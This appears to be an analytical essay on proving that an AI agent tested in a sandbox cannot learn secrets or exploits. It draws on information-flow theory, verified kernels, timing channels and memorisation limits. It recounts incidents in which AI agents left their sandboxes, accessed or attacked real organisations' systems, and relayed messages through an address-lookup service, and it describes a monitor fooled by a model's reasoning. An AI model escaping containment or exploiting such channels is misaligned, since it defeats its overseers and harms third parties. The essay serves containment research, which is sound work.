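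Thompson then held individual cells at constant values to see which mattered. A few cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. It also worked less well in a different part of the same chip. The chip's specification describes its cells as digital switches that interact only through their wires. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

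Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a case in 2002 that is closer to the designers' problem. They tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, by varying the connections between transistors. Some of the successful circuits instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. Someone who checked the parts list would have found no receiver and concluded that the circuit could get no information about the computers in the room.

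In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but the seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The program allowed this because agents could push themselves along whether or not they were standing on the ground, and any box they were holding moved with them. The researchers had not realized that these rules made box riding possible.

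A score guided these searches through a great many trials. The hide-and-seek agents played hundreds of millions of games. An agent that spends one week in a sandbox gets far fewer attempts, but unlike an evolutionary algorithm, it can read the documentation and reason about where a flaw is likely to be.

### An agent as part of its environment

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning agent as an automaton, a machine that follows fixed rules, running inside its environment. Theories of learning agents usually treat the two as separate systems that exchange only actions and observations. In the paper's model, the environment updates cell by cell under a fixed local rule, as a cellular automaton does. Some cells hold the agent's internal state, Θ, and others hold its input, X, and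 its output, Y. One function calculates the agent's next internal state from X and Θ, and another calculates its output.

The boundary bᵏ(Θ) is the set of outside cells that can influence the agent's internal state over k steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if

bᵏ(Θ) = X

for some k, the usual description is correct, and the agent interacts with the rest of the world only through its observations and actions. For the sandbox, this means that the designers' list of inputs has to include everything that can influence the agent's internal state.

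Conway's Game of Life is one such environment. It is a grid in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its eight neighbours. If an agent occupies a block of 10 by 10 cells, 44 cells outside the block can influence it within one step, and 96 within two steps. If the designers declared only one of the 44 as the agent's screen, they would leave 43 inputs undeclared. The circuit-board tracks in Bird and Layzell's experiment were also undeclared inputs.

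Lewandowski and colleagues developed this theory to study agents that must keep learning because the world is always bigger than they are. Their paper does not discuss sandboxes. The theory's condition is easy to check on a grid with known rules, but much harder in a data centre, where nobody has a complete list of what can influence a processor.

### Sandboxes with an open connection

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's fuller analysis in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret string from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said it had no internet access, but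 a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In one case, the model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk. A bound calculated from the declared interface would have put the amount the model could learn about real companies close to zero.

Anthropic also took a long time to learn what its own test environments had been connected to. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some of the tests with internet access. The fourth case dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four cases and no others as severe.

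The models had plenty of evidence that they were on the real internet but interpreted it differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica, but later realised its mistake and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, the copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as coming from real systems.

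In July, Anthropic thought that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now considers the reasoning biased and regrets relying on the models' statements about their beliefs. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. An auditor who infers the actual interface from what an agent writes about it could make the same mistake.

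An agent's beliefs do not change the information it has. If a model mistakes a real customer list for an invented one, it still has the list, and the mutual information between the list and the history is the same.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet in that test, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The declared interface therefore included the internet, and a bound calculated from it would have been enormous. In Anthropic's four cases, the calculated bound would have been small but wrong.

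### A gap after the repairs

OpenAI had a similar problem even after improving its sandboxes. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July, and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced better security and monitoring on August 18. On September 20, an agent without permission to use the internet sent questions to a public chatbot through a service that the sandbox used to look up internet addresses. OpenAI said that this "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and paused the training of its most capable models again.

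The lookup service shows how a declared interface can be wrong. A designer might list it as a tool that returns addresses and allow a few bytes for each reply. If it can also relay messages, the replies can contain any information the chatbot has.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's approach since then. According to the summary in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a direct connection to the live internet. It limits the files, tools and network resources they can use, separates workloads with virtual machines, and blocks outside connections at both the network and cloud infrastructure levels.

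OpenAI acknowledges that it still cannot guarantee that a more capable model won't get through, so it has its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet, break out of the sandbox or contact other isolated agents. This is a sensible way to find differences between the declared and actual interfaces, but a failed attempt does not prove there are none. With the weakened version of AES, a model found nothing at first and then succeeded after a little encouragement.

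A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That limits the harm an agent can do, but only weakly limits how much information reaches the agent. A connection that carries a million bits per second could deliver 35 million bits in that time, enough for about 270,000 keys.

### Proving that the software keeps secrets

The strongest reply to these examples is that designers can prove that the actual software keeps secrets, rather than trust a description of it. The leading example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access). Researchers have written well over a million lines of proof about seL4 for a computer to check.

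Buckley and colleagues explain the idea behind its proof of secrecy. Take two runs of the system that start in the same state, except that a secret in one part of it, called High, has a different value. If another part, called Low, goes through indistinguishable steps in both runs, no information flows from High to Low. Suppose the designers put the password in High and the agent in Low. The agent's history is then equally probable whatever the password is, so

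I(W;H) = 0.

This requires no samples and no estimate of the agent's intelligence.

The proof connects this property to the running program through a series of models, each more detailed than the last. The series starts with general statements about security and ends with the C code and the binary that the processor executes. At each stage, the researchers prove that the more detailed model does only what the less detailed one allows.

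However, this is not enough to protect a secret. Suppose a specification requires a function to return an integer but doesn't fix which one. A function that returns the secret password, encoded as an integer, satisfies that specification. The seL4 researchers solved this by making everything a program can observe deterministic in the specification, so that an implementation's replies can't depend on a secret in ways the specification doesn't.

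The original proofs were for 32-bit Arm processors, and researchers later extended them to 64-bit RISC-V processors. The proofs rule out leaks through stored data that the kernel tracks, such as the contents of memory. But *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) notes that the verification does not model time, so it cannot rule out leaks through delays.

### Adding time to the proof

*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) describes changes to seL4 meant to stop such leaks. The modified kernel divides the system into isolated domains. Whenever the processor switches between domains, the kernel clears the caches and similar records inside the processor core, and it makes every switch take as long as the slowest possible one. It also divides the larger caches outside the core so that no two domains use the same section.

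The last step is necessary because clearing a cache takes longer if the previous program has written a lot of data. If the agent could distinguish 50 different durations, each switch could carry up to 5.6 bits, and 23 switches would be enough for a 128-bit key. When all switches take the same time, their duration carries no information.

These measures worked well on ordinary Arm and x86 processors but did not remove every leak, because those processors keep some records that no available instruction can clear. Wistoff and colleagues later added such an instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor and found that it eliminated all the known leaks of this kind. The addition made the chip only 0.4% larger.

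Buckley and colleagues then set out to prove that such measures are sufficient. The difficulty is that delays depend on the exact order in which a program accesses memory, and manufacturers deliberately leave that order unspecified. Buckley and colleagues therefore consider the set of all addresses that a program might access, and prove their result for every possible sequence of accesses within that set. Their theorem has three conditions:

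1. The kernel satisfies a slightly stronger version of the original secrecy property.
2. The kernel accesses only addresses that belong to the domain currently running.
3. Every switch between domains clears and pads correctly.

If these conditions hold, no secret from another domain reaches any part of the modelled hardware that the running domain can observe, including the clock.

The theorem also depends on a model of the hardware. The processor must keep the sections of the cache separate, and the time needed to clear a cache must have a known maximum. The model has a single processor core that runs one thread at a time. It leaves out memory controllers, limited bandwidth on shared connections, and physical signals such as heat, power use and electromagnetic radiation, the last of which Bird and Layzell's circuits used. The proof does not cover a program whose running time depends on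 a secret, such as a badly written encryption routine. In 2023, Buckley and colleagues were still working to connect their theorem to the full seL4 proofs.

So far, the theorem covers only domains that do not communicate. The designers could work within this limit by putting the whole simulated office in one domain and the company's secrets in another. But a large language model runs on many specialised chips, usually far from the machine that carries out its commands, and the theorem does not cover those chips or the network connecting them to that machine.

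A proof about the kernel also cannot show that the designers configured the sandbox correctly. If they allow a program in the agent's domain to use a network card with a working internet connection, the kernel will enforce that policy. In Anthropic's four cases, the connection was open because of a misconfiguration, so a verified kernel would not by itself have closed it. A machine without network hardware would remove this risk, although the designers would still need a way to pass the agent's commands in and the replies out.

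The designers can calculate how confident they need to be that the actual interface matches the declared one. In the earlier example with 1,024 possible passwords, suppose the declared interface reveals nothing about the password, but any mismatch could reveal it completely. To keep the agent's chance of guessing the password below one in a hundred, the designers have to be at least 99.1% sure there is no mismatch. That much confidence would be hard to justify for a sandbox on a large network, given that OpenAI's agent found a gap about a month after the company announced its improvements.

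## What a certificate would have to prove

At the outset, the designers hoped to prove that I(W;H) ≤ b for every agent. That statement does not mention what the agent already knew, what anyone can compute from the history afterwards, or how much damage the fact allows. A complete certificate has to specify six things:

1. The class of agents it covers.
2. What those agents know at the start, K, or an assumption about it, such as that K is independent of the password.
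3. The actual interface, including delays and bugs.
4. The outside fact or exploit in question, W.
5. A limit, T, on the computing that anyone will apply to what comes out of the test.
6. A measure of harm, which gives the damage from each possible action for each possible value of W, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Let M be everything that leaves the test, including the agent's notes, any changes to its weights and the transcripts. The certificate then takes this form, for every agent in the class:

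greatest expected harm using K and M ≤ 2^b × greatest expected harm using K alone.

"Greatest" means the most an attacker can achieve in T steps. The attacker could be the agent after deployment, or someone who reads the transcripts. Suppose the harm is 1 for typing the right password and 0 for anything else. If b is 0, the test has not improved the attacker's chances, and if b is 3, it has multiplied them by at most eight.

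### Why an average number of bits is the wrong measure

Here b is a number of bits, but it is not mutual information. Researchers in quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program reveals about its secrets, began with mutual information too. In 2009, Geoffrey Smith showed what was wrong with it by comparing two short programs, which Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, works through in full. For a random 128-bit key, they do the following:

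- The all-or-nothing program prints the whole key if the key is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1.
- The last-bits program always prints the last 17 bits of the key.

The all-or-nothing program gives away the entire key one time in eight. The last-bits program leaves 111 bits of the key unknown, so an attacker's best guess is right about once in 10³³ attempts. Yet the mutual information between the key and the output is 17 bits for the last-bits program and 16.17 bits for the all-or-nothing program, so by that measure the last-bits program leaks slightly more.

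Smith's alternative starts from the vulnerability, V, which is the probability that an attacker's best single guess is right. The min-entropy is log₂(1/V), and the min-entropy leakage is

log₂( V(W|H) / V(W) ),

where V(W|H) is the attacker's average chance after seeing the history. The all-or-nothing program raises that chance from 2^−128 to about 2^−3, a leakage of 125 bits. The last-bits program leaks 17 bits by this measure, as before.

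Min-entropy leakage also gives the designers a more sensible target. They wanted to keep the chance of a correct guess below one in a hundred. With 1,024 possible passwords, that chance can rise by a factor of about 10, which is a min-entropy leakage of 3.4 bits. The limit of 0.02 bits of mutual information guards against the same danger but also rules out fairly harmless sandboxes. For example, a sandbox that reveals which half of the list contains the password leaks one bit by either measure, but the chance of a correct guess is still only one in 512.

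### The worst case over prior beliefs

Min-entropy leakage depends on how probable each password was to begin with. The largest value over all such prior beliefs is the min-capacity. For an observer that only watches, it is

log₂ Σ max p(h|w),

where the sum runs over the possible histories h, and the maximum is the highest probability that any secret w gives to that history. Take the shared disk whose busy signal is wrong 11% of the time. Each of the two readings has a probability of at most 0.89, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.78, or 0.83 bits per reading. The Shannon capacity was only half a bit.

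*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) extends this to observers that act. If the system is deterministic, the designers only need to count the different histories the secret could produce under the way of acting that allows the most. Suppose the sandbox has a login page that checks the real password, and the agent may try 100 of the 1,024 possibilities. It can succeed on any of the 100 attempts or on none, which makes 101 histories and a min-capacity of 6.7 bits. The agent's chance of finding the password is 101 in 1,024, because after 100 failures it can still guess once more.

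Min-capacity is useful for a certificate because it covers every measure of harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the attacker needs the whole key, half of it, or any one of a thousand users' passwords, the expected gain rises by a factor of at most 2 to the power of the min-capacity. This is the "miracle theorem" of Alvim and colleagues, which Mestel cites. The limit also applies to other secrets that affect the history only through W. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes min-capacity as the most robust estimate of leakage for these reasons.

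The theorem covers an agent that arrives with strong suspicions about the password. With a one-time pad, however, the history depends on both the key and the message, so the designers have to treat both as secrets when they calculate the min-capacity. The attackers that the theorem compares also have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover an exploit that already follows from code the attacker has.

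### No flow at all, or a little

The min-capacity is zero only if the probability of each history is the same for every secret. This property is called noninterference, and the seL4 researchers proved it for their kernel. *Belief in Information Flow* points out that noninterference is too strict for programs that have to reveal something to do their job. The login page is one such program, since rejecting a guess reveals that the guess was wrong. A policy such as "at most k bits per run" would allow the login page.

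Such policies are harder to check than noninterference. Two runs that differ only in the secret are enough to expose a violation of noninterference if the agent can tell them apart. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, prove that no fixed number of runs is always enough to refute a claim that one program leaks no more than another. The usual technique for proving noninterference, which analyses copies of a program side by side, therefore does not work for these policies.

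For deterministic systems with finitely many states, Mestel proves that leakage grows either as the logarithm of the running time or in proportion to it, and gives an efficient algorithm for telling which. He treats logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous. If a secret affects only the minute at which a server restarts, and the server restarts at most once, a week has 10,081 possible histories and can leak at most 13.3 bits. A second week would add only one more bit. A secret that affects a status symbol every minute could leak 10,080 bits in the same week. But 13.3 bits is enough to reveal a four-digit door code, so a system classed as safe can still leak a small secret in full. The algorithm's running time also depends on the number of states, and a sandbox with gigabytes of memory has far too many for the algorithm to be practical.

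A single bit can be enough to cause harm. Suppose an attacker believes there is a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw in the compression library, too low to justify a month of searching. Then a crash report in the sandbox shows that there is one. Learning whether the flaw exists gives the attacker only 0.08 bits on average, yet it changes what the attacker does. This is consistent with the miracle theorem, because the attacker could have searched anyway and wasted the month 99 times out of 100. The designers should therefore calculate the harm for an attacker that always tries, even when success looks unlikely.

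### Safety proofs built on world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related kind of proof. It uses a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee is about what the AI does, so an agent could know the administrator's password and still meet the specification, as long as it never used the password harmfully.

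A proof of ignorance would not have to predict everything the agent might do after deployment, but it would have to account for everything that reaches the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include all relevant effects and, where possible, to err on the side of including too many. When a system involves people, they suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. The designers could do this for a staff member who plays a simulated colleague. If the model allows any message of up to 1,200 characters, drawn from a set of 95, each message can carry at most about 7,900 bits. This limit holds whichever of those messages the colleague sends, but it is far too high to rule out leaking a password.

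Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to account for doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The designers needed to be 99.1% sure that nothing undeclared reached the agent. Over a week of 10,080 one-minute steps, this requires ε to be less than about one in a million.

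Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible despite the world's complexity, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world. This is a reasonable argument for proofs about actions, but it does not help much with exploits. The designers would have to find every exploitable flaw in the company's software before they could include those flaws in a world model.

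Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing such proofs. It dropped the plan because general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The programme would instead build better tools for these models to use, with a formally verified firewall as a possible first demonstration.

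In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann considered it less likely that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The programme had moved £18 million into its tools and would start its applications with cybersecurity. That work could help the designers more directly than a better bound on learning. If someone proves that no archive can make the compression library overwrite memory, the agent has no such flaw to find, however long it thinks. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the work of proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. Another open problem on her list is how to convince outsiders that a proof is about the system actually in use.

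### What the agent can carry out of the test

An agent can later use only what it keeps. A language model's weights usually stay the same while it works, so whatever it learns during the week is in its notes and its context, the text it is currently processing. If the developers freeze the weights and delete everything else, including the transcripts, M is empty. The agent they deploy is then identical to the one that entered the sandbox, and b is zero. This bound also covers exploits the agent worked out for itself, which the bounds on what it observes do not.

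The same reasoning applies when a little information gets out. Suppose M is m bits long. An attacker without M could guess it at random, with probability 2^−m of being right, and run the same attack using the guess. On average, this would do at least 2^−m times as much harm as the attack does with the real M. So M can increase the greatest expected harm by a factor of at most 2^m, even for an attacker with limited computing time.

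To get a strong guarantee, the designers would have to let very little information out of the sandbox. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so releasing it could increase the harm by a factor of 101. Choosing which agent to deploy also lets information out. If the developers test 1,000 versions of an agent and keep the best, their choice depends on what happened in the sandbox and can carry up to 10 bits of information.

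If the developers train the agent on its experiences in the sandbox, the limit depends on how much its weights can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this by training models on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold 28 million 128-bit keys.

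*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for another family of transformers on a different task. All these figures show what ordinary training achieved, but a certificate needs the most that any training could achieve. Morris and colleagues prove that a model cannot memorise more than the entropy of its trained weights, so the safe limit for 16-bit parameters is 16 bits per parameter.

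The developers could train only a small LoRA adapter and leave the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports storage of about 2 bits per adapter parameter for one model, again as a lower bound. For several models, the measured storage was zero with the largest dataset, although training had clearly changed the adapter. The method counts a sequence only once the adapter has learned it well enough, so it misses partial learning, and a measured zero doesn't show that no information left the environment.

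An adapter with a million 16-bit parameters could hold at most 16 million bits, or 125,000 keys of 128 bits each. To ensure that it could not hold even one key, the developers could train at most seven parameters.

### Three test environments

The kind of test determines how many of the six conditions the designers can meet. They could train an agent from scratch in a small world whose source code they know completely. They could raise an agent in a "simbox", a simulated society without modern knowledge. Or they could test a pretrained language model on real software, as in the office sandbox. The table shows the facts that the designers could certify the agent did not learn during the test. It assumes that the actual interface matches the declared one, and that nobody who knows the fact in question sends anything into the sandbox.

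| Outside fact | Small world | Simbox | Office sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password drawn at random once everything else is fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A password that already existed | Yes, if the program does not depend on it | Only if no modern text shaped the world | No |
| A flaw in the compression library | Yes, if the simulator does not use the library | Only if no modern text shaped the world | Only with a proof that there is no such flaw |
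| A general mathematical method, such as a fast way to factor large numbers | Only with assumptions about computing | Only with assumptions about computing | Only with assumptions about computing |

### A small world with known source code

Suppose a two-kilobyte program simulates a few rooms in which the agent has to find food. The agent starts with random weights, so it knows almost nothing beyond what its designers built into the learning algorithm. It has no one-time-pad keys for decoding harmless-looking data. The program is short enough for auditors to read every line and check whether any of it depends on the administrator's password. If the world is deterministic and has only a few thousand states, they could also use Mestel's algorithm to see how fast any remaining input could leak.

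The agent cannot learn about the compression library if neither the program nor the software that runs it contains the library. The agent may still discover bugs in the simulator, as the hide-and-seek agents did. This matters if the company uses the same software in its products.

The condition on computing is harder to meet. Mathematics is the same in every world, so no choice of source code can prevent an agent from discovering a fast way to factor large numbers. An agent looking for food is very unlikely to do so, but to prove that it won't, the designers would have to limit the computation and assume that factoring is hard.

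The main weakness of this test is that the agent isn't useful. It can't fix bugs in the company's software, and once the developers train it on real code and documents, we can no longer assume it knows almost nothing.

### A simulated society without modern knowledge

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes a more ambitious version of the same idea. Agents would grow up together in simulated historical or fantasy worlds ("simboxes"), with magic in place of technology. They would learn nothing about computers and would have no concept of a simulation. The simboxes would test whether a given AI design produces agents that care about others, including after they gain power over their world. Most agents would spend their entire existence in the simbox, and at most a few bits about them, such as their scores, would leave it.

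Cannell argues that intelligence is of little use without knowledge. John von Neumann, raised in a village in 400 BCE, might at best have become another Plato. Cannell accepts that a superintelligence with vast computing power could perhaps infer the rough shape of the outside world from one short lifetime in the simbox. But he estimates that this would take about as much computing as an entire civilisation, which the developers would notice, and he proposes agents at about the human level. The argument relies on the computing limit T. It is plausible for the agents he has in mind, but it is not a proof, and it does not cover the case where someone later gives the agent's memories to a stronger system.

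Commenters raised practical objections. One of them, beren, argued that developers could not use the internet as training data and would have to recreate, inside the simulation, how a civilisation produces its knowledge. This would be so slow and expensive that competitors who skipped it would finish first. Cannell replied that the simulation would cost little compared with the AI itself. He expected an agent to need about 20 years of experience, which he thought parallel computing could compress into around ten weeks. Another commenter, janus, doubted that anyone knew how to make such agents learn language from scratch, without the human text that language models learn from. The leading models of 2026 still learn from human text, so beren and janus have been right so far about which route developers would take.

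Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) is more favourable, but raises the concern that a simbox realistic enough to test an agent's values may be harder to keep the agent inside. This trade-off is severe for a certificate. Cannell suggests that language models could generate the worlds, down to individual blades of grass, and that people might enter them as characters to guide the agents. But a language model trained on modern text contains a lot of information about the modern world, and the designers would have to prove that none of it affected what the agents saw. A filter for anachronisms could miss information carried by word choice or the layout of a city. Dalrymple and colleagues put a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale of world models, at level 1 of 5.

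In reply to beren, Cannell wrote that the aim is to filter out modern knowledge, not to prevent all transfer of information, because preventing all transfer would make any simulation impossible. That may be enough for his purpose, but it doesn't give the designers a value for b. They could get one by letting only a short score leave the simbox. However, Cannell would allow full transfer for agents whose potential benefits are high enough compared with the risk. Those are the agents developers would want to deploy, and the limit on M would no longer protect anyone from what the agents had learned.

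### A language model working on real software

In the office sandbox, the designers can still certify a password if the administrator draws it at random after everything else is fixed and the proofs of isolation cover the actual machines.

If the password already existed, the condition on prior knowledge fails, and filtering the training data doesn't give the designers a number to use in the proof.

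The condition on computing fails for the flaw in the compression library because the agent can read the code. The designers could hide the code and show the agent only whether its bug fixes pass, but then they would no longer be testing the work it is supposed to do.

They could also freeze the weights and erase everything else. The certificate would then hold with b = 0, because the test adds nothing to what the agent could do without it. But the agent may be able to do a great deal without it. If the agent finds the flaw in 30% of week-long tests, a deployed copy with no memory of the test has the same 30% chance in its first week on the live servers, and a 97% chance of finding the flaw at least once in ten such weeks.

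In this case, the designers are better off keeping the transcripts and looking for the flaw in them. If they find it and repair it on every live server, no one can use it to do harm there, and the designers don't have to prove that the agent didn't learn it. This works only for flaws they recognise, and other companies may keep running the old version of the library.
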